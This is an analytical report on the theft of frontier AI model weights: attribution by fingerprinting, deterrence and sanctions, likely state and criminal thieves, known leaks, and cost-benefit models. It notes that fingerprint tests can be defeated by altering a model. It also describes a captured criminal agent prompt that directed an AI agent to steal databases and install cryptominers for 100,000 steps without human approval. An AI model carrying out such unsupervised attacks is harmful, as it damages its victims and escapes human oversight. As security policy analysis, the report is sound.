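Testing many suspects can produce more false matches than real ones. If a test wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models, and one of 700 suspects is a real copy, the test will flag about eight models, seven of them wrongly. *SELF* (2025) warns that tests based on a model's internal numbers often give many false alarms or fail when someone has altered the model. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most existing methods rely on experimentally chosen thresholds or trained classifiers and lack firm statistical guarantees. An owner might accept that uncertainty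 in an internal investigation, but a government considering sanctions should want to know the error rate.

A model distilled from Claude, meaning one trained on Claude's answers, may pick up some of Claude's preferences, so similar answers alone wouldn't prove that a company had stolen the weights. This matters most for the Chinese companies that the United States already accuses of distillation, which are also among the most likely suspects in a theft.

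Researchers are still improving the tests. *EverTracer* (2025) proposes checking whether a suspect model has memorised particular data the owner trained it on, and reports better results than earlier methods. But *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) points out that most studies consider ordinary changes to a model rather than a host trying to defeat the test. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) finds that extensive further training can weaken fingerprints based on weights. Nobody has publicly tried any of these methods on a stolen frontier model. They would probably identify an unaltered copy on a public service, but could leave doubt about the origin of a heavily altered one.

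### Use behind closed doors

| What the thief does | What the owner can examine | Likely evidence from fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the file | The weights | Strong, unless somebody has altered them heavily |
| Sells access to the model | Its answers | Strong for a plain copy, weaker for an altered one |
| Uses it to train another model, then releases that | The new model | Hard to tell from ordinary distillation |
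| Runs it privately in a government or laboratory | Nothing | None |

Banerjee thinks states are unlikely to publish a stolen model because exposing the theft would harm their diplomatic relations. So fingerprinting mostly discourages thieves who want to sell access, and they already had little chance of making money.

People can expose a theft even when fingerprinting can't. Suppose each person who knows where a model came from has a 0.1% chance of exposing it in any month, and the thief uses it for two months. The chance of exposure is about 4% if 20 people know and about 86% if 1,000 do. The 0.1% rate is invented, but a fleet of 30,000 agents would probably be much harder to hide than one copy in a hacking unit, unless most of the fleet's users didn't know where the model came from.

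The victim's government might also learn about the theft from its own spies. It may then hesitate to accuse anyone publicly, because the evidence could expose its source.

### Why punishment does little to stop North Korea

The United States has been quick to blame North Korea for stealing cryptocurrency. The FBI named North Korea five days after the Bybit theft and two days after the Binance theft. The Treasury sanctioned the Lazarus Group, a name for North Korea's state hackers, in 2019, and has since sanctioned several mixers. American prosecutors have charged North Korean hackers but can't arrest them while they stay at home. Investigators sometimes recover money. They recovered about $30 million from the Ronin theft, but this was only about a tenth of the amount stolen, after adjusting for changes in price. About 4% of the money stolen from Bybit was frozen.

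A simple calculation helps explain why this doesn't stop the thefts:

**expected penalty = chance of being blamed × extra harm from the punishment**

North Korea is almost certain to be blamed for a large theft, but the blame does it little extra harm because it was already under heavy sanctions. A new punishment would have had to cost it more than a quarter of its 2024 foreign-currency revenue to cancel out even the lowest estimate of its Bybit proceeds, $978 million. Stopping the brokers who buy the coins might do that, but it would take China's help.

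### What a weight thief would risk

China has much more to lose from retaliation than North Korea. Suppose sanctions and lost trade would cost it $5 billion, and it thinks there is a 10% chance of being blamed for a theft. The expected penalty is $500 million, five times Banerjee's guess at what a country might pay for a frontier model. That should discourage theft for ordinary commercial use. It may not be enough if the government thinks the model could help it win an AI race, or if the intelligence service that wants the weights doesn't bear the cost of the sanctions.

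Prosecution mainly threatens people whom the victim's police can reach. American law allows up to 15 years in prison for stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. An employee in California has good reason to fear that, as Williams's 87-month sentence for selling hacking tools suggests, but a military hacker in Beijing can avoid arrest by staying out of countries that might extradite him.

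Developers can also respond by improving their security, even if they never learn who the thief was. Suppose a thief could steal four models in a row, each worth $100 million. If the developer discovers the first theft and shuts the thief out, the thief loses the other three, worth $300 million. The thief would also struggle to find another target, because few companies have frontier weights and a theft from one would alert the others.

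But Dean estimates that even a top-priority government effort would need about 12 months to raise a developer's security from a level that usually stops crime syndicates to one that usually stops the most capable states. A thief who still had access could steal several more models during that year.

### The penalties for distillation so far

The American response to distillation, which began in earnest in April 2026, is the nearest recent precedent for how a government might punish weight theft. On 22 April, a House committee voted 43–0 to approve the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, according to The Lobby's bill tracker, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). In a memo the next day, the White House promised to share information with AI companies and "explore a range of measures" against foreign distillers.

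Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* explains that the bill would give the government 180 days to identify the foreign companies responsible. The government would publish their names, and officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, a Commerce Department blacklist that restricts access to American technology. The president could also choose to freeze their assets.

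The administration threatened to act without waiting for the bill. On 23 July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for distillation that amounted to theft, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, found that the United States hadn't put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List for distillation by mid-October.

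| Measure | Effect | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|
| White House memo | Information sharing and a promise to consider penalties | Issued in April, with no penalties attached |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Public list of distillers, possible blacklisting and asset freezes | Approved by committee in April, but not law by mid-November |
| Sanctions or Entity List for distillation | Loss of access to American finance or technology | Threatened in July, with none publicly known |
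| AI Cyber Defense Act | Voluntary standards for preventing distillation | Introduced in October |
| Rule on overseas computing | Licences for large-scale Chinese use of advanced American chips abroad | In force since 19 November |

Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026), which still urged the government to pass the theft act, is the source for the act's status in mid-November. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes the October bill.

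More than seven months after the White House memo, no company was publicly known to have faced sanctions for distillation. Just Security sees some value in holding back, because the government can offer to drop a penalty if the company changes its behaviour. But the threat has to be believable, and Just Security warns that sanctions could burden American cloud companies and firms that use Chinese open-weight models. China threatened countermeasures in July and accused the United States of "AI hegemonism", according to TechCentral's *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms*.

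A government would probably punish weight theft more harshly than distillation. The Straits Times notes that distillation isn't illegal, whereas breaking into a company and copying its trade secrets clearly is. But the evidence could be weaker, because distillers send their questions to the developer's servers, while someone who runs stolen weights privately never has to contact the developer again.

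### Chip controls as a threat

Cutting off access to chips may be the strongest threat against a Chinese AI lab. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all its overseas computing. A six-month delay would hurt Moonshot much more than a two-month lead from stolen weights would help. The estimate of release times comes from unnamed people familiar with the company, so it is only a rough guide.

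But a punishment can deter theft only if the lab can avoid it by not stealing. The overseas computing rule already applies to Chinese companies whether they steal weights or not. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States also added the Singapore-based data centre company Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian firms to the Entity List on 23 November. Megaspeed's case was about access to restricted chips, not distillation.

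Congress may soon further reduce American officials' bargaining power. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that by early December, lawmakers negotiating the annual defence bill had agreed to include three sets of chip restrictions. One would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Lau and colleagues describe an updated version that would make the ban permanent. If the bill becomes law, it will make a large fleet of chips harder to build, but American officials will have less left to threaten in response to a theft.

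### Did the 2015 agreement reduce theft?

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support online theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with commercial hacking the year before, and its officials were openly considering sanctions in the weeks before the agreement. The agreement is therefore one of the few chances to see whether the threat of punishment can change a powerful state's behaviour.

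In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye examined 262 network break-ins by 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It found that the number of active break-ins had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and FireEye still saw 13 groups breaking into companies afterwards.

The timing fits better with an effect from the May 2014 charges than with the agreement being the only cause. But Xi was also reorganising the military and cracking down on corruption, which could have stopped officers from hacking companies for private gain. FireEye thought that both Chinese reforms and American pressure had contributed. The hackers may also have become more selective and harder to detect, and FireEye could count only the break-ins it knew about.

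Even at the start, the agreement didn't stop all the hacking. Another security company, CrowdStrike, reported in October 2015 that hackers linked to the Chinese government had targeted seven American technology and drug companies within weeks of the deal. By late 2018, a senior NSA official had accused China of breaking the agreement, and American prosecutors had charged two more Chinese hackers over a long campaign of commercial theft.

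A similar 90% fall in attempts to steal weights would cut expected thefts by 90%, if the chance of success stayed the same. But a government that cuts back on hacking will probably start with its least valuable operations, and frontier weights would be among the last targets it gave up. The 2015 agreement also left governments free to spy for national security, so China could argue that it didn't cover weights that an intelligence service stole for its own use.

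### Could a theft lead to sabotage?

The victim's government could also attack the thief's AI systems. In *AI 2027*, the United States responds to China's theft with cyberattacks on China's leading AI company. The attacks do little serious damage because China has already moved much of its computing to a well-protected site. Both countries then reposition military forces around Taiwan.

The story is a plausible warning, but it depends on the United States discovering the theft quickly, identifying the thief correctly and deciding to attack. If each step has a 70% chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three is 34%. The cyberattacks in the story also largely fail, which gives China little reason to expect a harmful response. Dean expects China to improve its security for fear of American sabotage, which would weaken the threat further.

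In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. If one country tried to gain a decisive lead in AI, its rivals could disrupt the project with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, attack its data centres. Each country would hold back because it expects this response. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear idea of mutual assured destruction.

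Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the nuclear comparison in a 2025 commentary for RAND. One difference is that nuclear deterrence threatens a response to an attack that everyone would notice, while AI sabotage requires a government to judge when a rival's research has become too dangerous. A government that waits too long may find that the rival already has its lead, but acting too early may start a conflict over a project that would have failed anyway.

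The idea applies even less well to stolen weights. A training run uses a huge, identifiable set of chips for months, so a saboteur has something to target. A thief with a finished model can keep copies in several places and run each one on a few servers. Sabotage could stop the thief from running many copies at once or training a successor, but destroying one data centre wouldn't get rid of the model.

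A violent response would also be hard to justify over stolen weights that may give the thief only a two-month lead. It would be easier to justify if the model could greatly speed up AI research or help build biological weapons, but that kind of model would be the most tempting to steal.

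## Who would try to steal weights, and what do known cases show?

Who would try to steal a model's weights depends on what the model can do and who could run it. A model that could greatly speed up AI research would mainly tempt a government that wants to lead in AI, while one that is good at hacking would also interest spies and criminals. The comparison with cryptocurrency assumes that a thief wants weights about as much as North Korea wants coins, so this section starts with North Korea.

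### What North Korea would want from AI

In April 2026, soon after news broke that outsiders were using Claude Mythos, the security company Recorded Future argued in *Lazarus Doesn't Need AGI* that North Korea would want the same kind of access. To steal cryptocurrency, hackers have to research targets, invent fake software developers to befriend a company's engineers, explore the victim's network and launder the proceeds. If AI did some of this work, the same number of hackers could rob more exchanges. North Korea therefore only needs to make its existing operations 20–30% more productive, not win the AI race, and any model comparable to Mythos would do.

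The sanctions monitoring team counted $2.8 billion in thefts from more than 40 heists between January 2024 and September 2025. About $1.5 billion of that came from Bybit, which is excluded here because faster planning wouldn't create another exchange with that much to steal. The remaining $1.3 billion or so works out to roughly $740 million a year. By a rough estimate, a 25% increase would bring in about $190 million more each year. That may still be too high, because the extra heists would probably hit poorer targets.

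Even half that amount would give North Korea a good reason to want capable AI. But if any comparable model will do, North Korea has little reason to steal weights, because it could modify an open-weight model or use somebody else's account. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Koreans were using Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies, even though Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in North Korea.

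Recorded Future sells intelligence about hackers, so it benefits when companies worry about them. It overstates North Korea's reliance on cyber theft by calling it the country's entire source of foreign currency, whereas the monitoring team attributed about a third to stolen cryptocurrency in 2024. A third is still enough to support Recorded Future's main argument.

### Things North Korea stole but couldn't easily sell

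North Korea's hackers seem to have motives besides money. In 2017, a South Korean lawmaker blamed them for stealing warship designs from the shipbuilder Daewoo the year before, in a theft of about 40,000 files that included some 60 classified military documents. North Korea builds its own submarines, so it could use such designs without finding a buyer.

North Korean hackers have spied even on Russia, a friendly country. Reuters reported in August 2023 that they had broken into NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a Russian missile maker, and stayed in its network for at least five months. Reuters couldn't establish what, if anything, they took.

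North Korean hackers can also steal a lot of data. In December 2023, police in Seoul accused a North Korean group called Andariel of stealing about 1.2 terabytes from South Korean organisations, including technical information on anti-aircraft laser weapons. That is more than twice the size of Kimi K2.6, a trillion-parameter open-weight model. But the total covers several victims, and taking smaller amounts from each is easier than taking one huge file from a single victim.

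The motives for stealing vaccine research are harder to interpret. In November 2020, Microsoft reported that two North Korean groups and a Russian one had targeted seven companies working on vaccines and treatments for COVID-19. It said security measures blocked most of the attacks, but some succeeded. The security company Kaspersky found that North Korean hackers had also broken into a vaccine maker and a health ministry that autumn. North Korea may have wanted the research to protect its own population, but some observers thought it planned to sell it.

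The closest precedent for stealing weights may be two intrusions at South Korean makers of chipmaking equipment, in December 2023 and February 2024. South Korea's intelligence service reported that North Korean hackers had taken product designs and photographs of the facilities. It suggested that North Korea might be preparing to make its own chips because sanctions kept it from buying them. Designs for this equipment are of little use without precision parts, pure materials and experienced engineers, which North Korea would struggle to get. If the intelligence service is right, North Korea will sometimes steal technology long before it can make full use of it.

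### Andariel's ransomware

In July 2024, American, British and South Korean agencies published a joint advisory about Andariel, which belongs to the Reconnaissance General Bureau. The agencies said the group sought designs for tanks, submarines, fighter aircraft, missiles and satellites, as well as information on uranium enrichment. To fund this espionage, the group attacked American healthcare organisations with ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays.

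American prosecutors charged an alleged member of the group, Rim Jong Hyok, on the same day. They said a Kansas hospital had paid a ransom of about $100,000 in bitcoin, and that the group had spent ransom money on servers for its espionage. According to the prosecutors, the group then took more than 17 gigabytes of unclassified data from NASA and more than 30 gigabytes from a defence contractor.

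Andariel apparently uses ransomware to fund its espionage. The sums are tiny next to the Bybit theft, so they are weak evidence of how North Korea's government divides its money. But Andariel is a good reason to doubt that North Korean hackers would always choose a cryptocurrency exchange over an AI company. An espionage unit with orders to get military technology can't switch to stealing cryptocurrency just because it is more profitable. An extra operation may not cost much either. RAND notes that states reuse their hacking tools many times, so one more attack costs far less than the tools themselves.

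North Korea probably has some interest in weights, mostly to get a hacking model it could run without an American company monitoring its use. One copy running on a server or two would be enough. Nothing in the public record suggests that it has tried to steal one. Its spies would also have to weigh stealing a model against stealing missile and submarine designs, which its weapons programmes can use immediately.

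An attempt might instead begin by chance. Recorded Future points out that North Korea places its workers at foreign companies under false identities. A worker who took a job at an AI company or one of its suppliers for the salary might end up with access to model weights worth much more.

### China and Russia

China has the strongest combination of motive and means. It is America's main rival in AI, and its companies have the chips and engineers to use a stolen model heavily. RAND cites a remark by Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, implying that China had more than 175,000 hackers. That is 25 times the highest estimate for North Korea's hacking workforce in 2019. In an April 2026 letter, Senators Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks warned AI companies that weights were "an especially valuable target" for China and that its hackers would be highly motivated (Office of Senator Banks, 2026).

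Chinese hackers and companies have stolen software before. In January 2010, Google disclosed that an attack from China had taken some of its intellectual property. In 2018, an American jury convicted the Chinese wind turbine maker Sinovel of stealing turbine-control software from its American supplier, AMSC. An employee of AMSC's Austrian subsidiary had copied the code for Sinovel in 2011. Sinovel already had the turbines, so it could use the code right away and stop paying AMSC for it. A Chinese AI company with plenty of chips could similarly put stolen weights to use right away.

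Chinese AI companies, though, have better substitutes than Sinovel had. In November, a joint report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, mainly through distillation. The committee wants to discourage such extraction, so it has a reason to stress how much China gains from it. But if the report is right, Chinese companies have made substantial progress without any publicly known theft of weights.

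Russia probably couldn't spare as many chips, but its intelligence services could use a single copy of the weights for hacking or propaganda. They can also break into large technology companies. In January 2024, Microsoft disclosed that hackers from the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, had read its senior leaders' emails. In March, it added that they had accessed some of its source code. Russia also has Operation Zero, the broker that bought Peter Williams's stolen hacking tools, so a thief with weights to sell would know whom to approach first. No theft of weights by Russia is publicly known.

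### Criminals prefer running models

Criminal groups mostly want money, and extortion is their best chance of getting it from stolen weights. They also want AI to help them hack, but for that they tend to steal access to models that are already running.

In summer 2026, the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. It received more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, according to Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026). Most of the senders were looking for models they could use, trying stolen credentials or searching for exposed settings.

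One group sent the decoy its full instructions for an AI agent. The agent was to find victims, steal their databases and install software that mines cryptocurrency, working for up to 100,000 steps without human approval. The group was trying to use someone else's AI to make money from cryptocurrency, while the AI's owner paid for the computing. A thief with only the weights would have to find that computing separately.

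The decoy could attract only people searching the internet for easy victims, so it is weak evidence about what a skilled gang would do if it got inside a frontier developer. Such a gang might well copy the weights and demand a ransom.

### Five known cases

The table covers the best-known leaks, intrusions and prosecutions involving AI developers.

| Case | When | Did anyone take weights? | Was money the aim? | Outcome |
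|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI | October 2022 | Yes, in a break-in | Apparently not | Files spread online; nobody publicly identified the thief |
| OpenAI | Early 2023 | No, only details from internal discussions | Unknown | OpenAI kept it quiet; the press reported it in July 2024 |
| Meta's LLaMA | March 2023 | Yes, probably through approved access | Apparently not | Meta asked websites to remove copies; nobody publicly identified the leaker |
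| Mistral | January 2024 | Yes, in compressed form | Apparently not | Mistral confirmed the leak and traced it to a customer's employee |
| Linwei Ding, Google | From May 2022 | No, chip and data-centre secrets | Yes, through a start-up | Almost a year in prison; he is appealing |

### The people who want models public

NovelAI is a small company that sells AI tools for writing stories and drawing anime-style pictures. Within days of the launch of its image model, somebody broke into its code repositories and posted the weights and source code online, and hobbyists were soon running the model at home. The model was a modified version of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image model. It was popular, but governments would have had little interest in it.

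Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. The largest version had 65 billion parameters and performed about as well as some of the best models other companies had described. Because Meta had already shared the weights outside the company, the leaker probably didn't need to hack anything.

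The Mistral leak also began with legitimate access. In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called Miqu. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. He said it was an old, watermarked model that Mistral had built on Meta's open-weight Llama 2.

RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one known leak, and arguably two, had involved one of the most capable models of its time. It cited LLaMA and the Mistral model. Neither case is known to have involved a break-in, so they are poor evidence about how often hackers get through a developer's defences. They are more useful for understanding what happens when a developer gives copies to outsiders.

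Thieves who want to make a model public have a much easier time than other thieves. They don't need a buyer, so the poor resale market for weights doesn't deter them. Other people supply the computers to run the model, and the thieves have to hide only their own identities, not the model.

However, they now have fewer opportunities. Developers seldom give outside researchers the weights of their best models, and a modern frontier model is far too large to run on a home computer. Good open-weight models also give them less reason to risk prison by leaking weights. A powerful model that its developer refuses to release would tempt them most. The forum group's use of Mythos for harmless tasks suggests that curious outsiders do seek out such models, though the group never got the weights.

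All three leaks became public because somebody posted the files. A spy who copied a model would have had good reason to keep the theft secret. So although the people behind the known leaks apparently weren't after money, we can't conclude that most people who steal weights want to publish them.

### The intrusion at OpenAI

In early 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from employees' discussions about its technology, as *The New York Times* reported in July 2024. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models.

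OpenAI's executives told employees and the board about the intrusion in April 2023. They didn't tell the public, because the hacker hadn't taken information about customers or partners. They also didn't tell the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Outsiders can't check that belief, and nobody has publicly explained what the hacker wanted.

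The intrusion is most useful as evidence about disclosure. A leading AI developer knew that its technical secrets had been stolen, and the public learned about it from journalists more than a year later. A company might find it harder to keep quiet about stolen weights, but it would have an even stronger commercial reason to try.

### Linwei Ding and other insiders

RAND's experts generally agreed that insiders are a major source of risk, and the case of Linwei Ding supports that view. Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*, began uploading confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. The files described Google's AI chips, the software that lets the chips communicate, and the system that coordinates thousands of them into a supercomputer. He took no weights, but the files could have helped a Chinese company build the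 kind of computing system a thief needs to use weights on a large scale.

He seems to have wanted to get rich. A few months after the uploads began, a young Chinese technology company offered to make him its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company, Zhisuan. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document that mentions experience with Google's computing platform and adds, "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". The secrets were valuable to him as the basis for a business, so he didn't need a buyer for the files.

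Reports differ on how much he took. Mint mentions more than 500 files, while NDTV Profit cites an indictment that alleged more than 1,000. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) cites a Reuters figure of about 14,000 pages, of which 105, less than 1%, contained trade secrets. His lawyers argued that many Google employees and contractors could see the documents, and that nobody had proved he made commercial use of them.

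In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reports that a judge threw out the espionage convictions on 20 August because there was too little evidence that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison, above the recommended range of zero to six months.

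That is far below the 87 months that Williams received for selling hacking tools. An employee thinking about taking weights might consider the personal risk tolerable, although a court would probably treat a whole frontier model as a much larger loss. In October, the American government also sanctioned five Chinese entities with ties to Ding, according to Hess (2026), *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*. The State Department imposed the sanctions while Ding was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. It had not sanctioned any company for distillation by then, so stealing a company's files seems to bring a harsher response than distillation does.

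We can only guess how many other insiders might be leaking. Dean assumed that about five of the 1,000 employees with broad access to a leading American developer's secrets were passing them to China at the end of 2024. He chose this rate, 0.5%, to match the record of spies on the Manhattan Project. He also reports a poll of ten people at a security workshop in January 2025, who gave a 51% chance that a government AI project with 200 top researchers would include at least one foreign spy or coerced employee. If each researcher is equally likely to be compromised, the chance per person is about 0.36%, close to Dean's assumption. But Dean had access to the poll when he chose his numbers, so it doesn't independently support them.

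### Rival companies

A rival in the same country has the chips and staff to use stolen weights, but it can be taken to court. In 2016, the engineer Anthony Levandowski left Google's self-driving car project, now called Waymo, after downloading about 14,000 confidential files. Uber bought his start-up a few months later. Waymo sued Uber, which settled in 2018 by giving Waymo shares worth about $245 million. Levandowski was later sentenced to 18 months in prison, but Donald Trump pardoned him in January 2021.

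An American developer that secretly ran a competitor's model would face a similar lawsuit, and any employee who knew could expose it. It can also legally hire the competitor's researchers, who bring much of their knowledge with them. A large American developer is therefore unlikely to steal weights deliberately. A struggling company in a country with weak courts would have less to fear.

### What Congress has asked the developers

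On 30 September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He asked for data on all known attempts by China or other hostile actors to get the companies' weights illegally, and for information about the companies' defences. There are few known cases of anyone stealing weights, according to Alper's Reuters report on the letters, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*. Khanna warned that a theft by China could erase America's lead in AI with one click. The companies didn't immediately comment.

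Grassley and Banks had already written to nine companies in April. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley, Banks Press American AI Companies on Chinese Espionage Safeguards* lists all five of Khanna's companies (SpaceXAI under its earlier name, xAI) along with Microsoft, Amazon, Safe Superintelligence and Thinking Machines Lab. The senators asked how many Chinese citizens each company employed and how many of them had access to weights, according to Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (2026). But nationality is a crude guide to risk, since Williams was Australian and the person behind the Mistral leak worked for a customer.

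In August, Senator Banks's office published further questions asking how difficult it would be for China to steal the weights of developers' most powerful undisclosed models. No company is publicly known to have answered any of these requests with figures. Khanna's request for a count of failed attempts could be the most useful, because the record of cryptocurrency thefts lacks such a count.

### Why is the list so short?

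There are four plausible reasons why so few thefts of weights are known, and what we should expect developers to report depends on which of them apply.

| Explanation | What developers should have seen | What to expect as models improve |
|---|---|---|
| Few people want weights | Few serious attempts | Attempts stay rare |
| Defences are good | Many failed attempts | Thefts stay rare if security keeps up |
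| Thieves copy weights unnoticed | Fewer thefts than really happened | Some old thefts come to light |
| Models weren't yet worth the risk | Few serious attempts so far | Attempts rise |

Criminals probably have little motive to steal model weights, because they can make money more easily in other ways. China probably has a stronger motive, since its companies have put great effort into distilling American models.

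Good defences can't explain much about what states do or don't steal. On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The third level should stop most crime syndicates and disloyal insiders, but not an ordinary operation by a capable intelligence agency. The Financial Times relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters couldn't verify the report, but it fits Dean's April 2025 forecast that the leading American developer would be at about the third level by the end of 2026.

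Undetected copying is harder to rule out. The number of thefts that the public should expect to hear about is:

**expected public cases = thefts × chance that the owner finds out × chance that the public then hears**

Suppose spies have stolen frontier weights five times, owners discover 40% of such thefts, and a quarter of the discovered thefts become public. The expected number of public cases is then 0.5, and there is a 59% chance that there would be none. These percentages are invented, but they aren't extreme. Google didn't discover Ding's first uploads for about 19 months, according to his original indictment, and OpenAI kept its 2023 intrusion quiet. The ten people in Dean's poll gave a 47% chance that the American government would learn within a month if a state stole frontier weights in 2027.

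RAND warns that counting detected attacks will systematically underestimate how often advanced ones happen, because most of the top state operations its experts knew about never became public. But this doesn't show how many thefts are missing from the short list of known cases, or whether any are.

The last explanation, that models weren't yet worth the risk, fits the years up to 2025 quite well. Anyone could pay to use most of the best models, and free ones soon caught up. The explanation became weaker in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because of its hacking abilities. If thieves became much more interested then, they have had about eight months to act. A standard state operation typically takes a year, so many attempts could have begun without any succeeding yet.

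A combination of these explanations seems most likely. Criminals mostly had better things to steal, and states had little reason to hurry until recently. Good security may have stopped some of the weaker attackers. A few successful thefts by states could also have gone unnoticed or unreported, but public evidence can't settle whether any did.

### What the experts expected

Dean also reports a poll from a security workshop in Berkeley, California, on 16 November 2024. Of the 27 participants who answered, 21 agreed that a state would "most likely" steal frontier weights from an American company before 2030, four were neutral and two disagreed.

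The 78% is the share of respondents who agreed with the statement, not the chance they gave of a theft. People who put that chance anywhere from 55% to 99% could all have agreed. The sample was also small, and people who attend a workshop on AI security are probably more worried about theft than other experts. They answered before DeepSeek's R1 made good open-weight reasoning models available in January 2025, which made theft less attractive, and before developers began restricting their most dangerous models, which made it more attractive. Nobody has published a repeat of the poll.

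Two years have passed since then without a publicly known theft, but this hardly counts against the majority's view. If the risk is constant, a 50% chance of a theft over those five years is about 13% a year, which leaves a 76% chance of no theft in the first two years. Even a participant who was 90% confident of a theft by 2030 should have given about a 40% chance of none by now. A theft might also have stayed secret.

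## Is weight theft rarer, or only attempted by different attackers?

A thief who wants cash has good reason to leave model weights alone, while a government racing to lead in AI has good reason to want them. There are two hypotheses about how this affects the number of successful thefts a year, compared with thefts from a similar number of large cryptocurrency firms:

- **Fewer thefts:** Attackers who want money mostly stay away from weights, and states that want the model itself add few successful thefts. The total is well below the cryptocurrency rate.
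- **Different thieves:** Attackers who want money mostly stay away, but states add about as many successful thefts as those attackers would have carried out. The total is about the same as the cryptocurrency rate, or higher.

Under both hypotheses, poor resale value puts off most thieves. They differ on how much weight theft the strongest states add, and the true amount could easily fall between the two.

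An intelligence service has its own reasons to steal weights and would try whether or not criminal gangs did. The strongest states hardly appear in the record of cryptocurrency theft because they have little need to steal coins, so that record contains almost no information about how often they would try to steal something they wanted.

### When an attack is worth trying

A simple rule describes when a thief should go ahead:

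**try if success probability × (value in use − cost of complements) > cost of the operation + expected retaliation**

Value in use is how much more the asset is worth to this thief than the best substitute. The cost of complements, such as brokers or AI chips, is inside the brackets because the thief pays it only if the theft works. Retaliation is outside the brackets because a failed attempt can also lead to sanctions.

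| Term | Coins stolen by North Korea | Frontier weights |
|---|---|---|
| Success probability | Many known successes, unknown number of failures | Few targets and a very large file to move |
| Value in use | Close to the market price | Anything from almost nothing to billions of dollars |
| Cost of complements | The broker's cut | A server or two, or thousands of chips |
| Cost of the operation | Up to about $10 million | The same for a similar team, up to $1 billion for a top-priority operation |
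| Expected retaliation | Very little | Potentially large for China, small for North Korea |

For North Korea, an attempt on an exchange as rich as Bybit passes this test with a success probability of only about 1%.

Suppose a Chinese laboratory values a stolen model at $100 million and would spend $66 million a year on chips to run it heavily. Success would be worth $34 million in the first year. The operation would cost $10 million and the expected retaliation $500 million, the invented figure used earlier for China. The laboratory shouldn't try even if it is certain to succeed.

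If the Chinese government values the same model at $3 billion because it would speed up the country's own AI research, success is worth about $2.93 billion. The attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success is above 17%. The model's security and the cost of the attack are the same in both cases.

The rule doesn't account for the other work a team gives up when it spends a year on an AI developer. This matters because skilled teams are scarce. Hackers ordered to earn money could attack another cryptocurrency exchange instead, so stealing weights would have to earn them more than that. But hackers ordered to help their country's AI industry may have no better target.

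### Four scenarios

The next table compares four cases using invented attempt rates and success probabilities. The last column assumes that thefts happen independently and at a constant rate.

| Scenario | Attempts a year | Expected thefts a year | Chance of at least one theft in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct transfer from cryptocurrency | 2 at 10% | 0.20 | 63% |
| Motive discount | 0.2 at 10% | 0.02 | 10% |
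| Replacement | 0.2 at 10%, plus 0.5 at 40% by a top state | 0.22 | 67% |
| Replacement, but distillation satisfies the state | 0.2 at 10%, plus 0.05 at 40% by a top state | 0.04 | 18% |

In the first row, an analyst assumes that thieves try to steal weights as often as coins and succeed equally often. In the second row, the analyst cuts the number of attempts by 90% because weights are hard to sell. Expected thefts also fall by 90%, from one every five years to one every fifty.

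The third row keeps that cut and adds a powerful state that makes one attempt every two years. Total attempts are 0.7 a year, about two-thirds fewer than in the first row, but expected thefts are slightly higher because the average attempt has a 31% chance of success instead of 10%. The state accounts for about nine in ten of the expected thefts.

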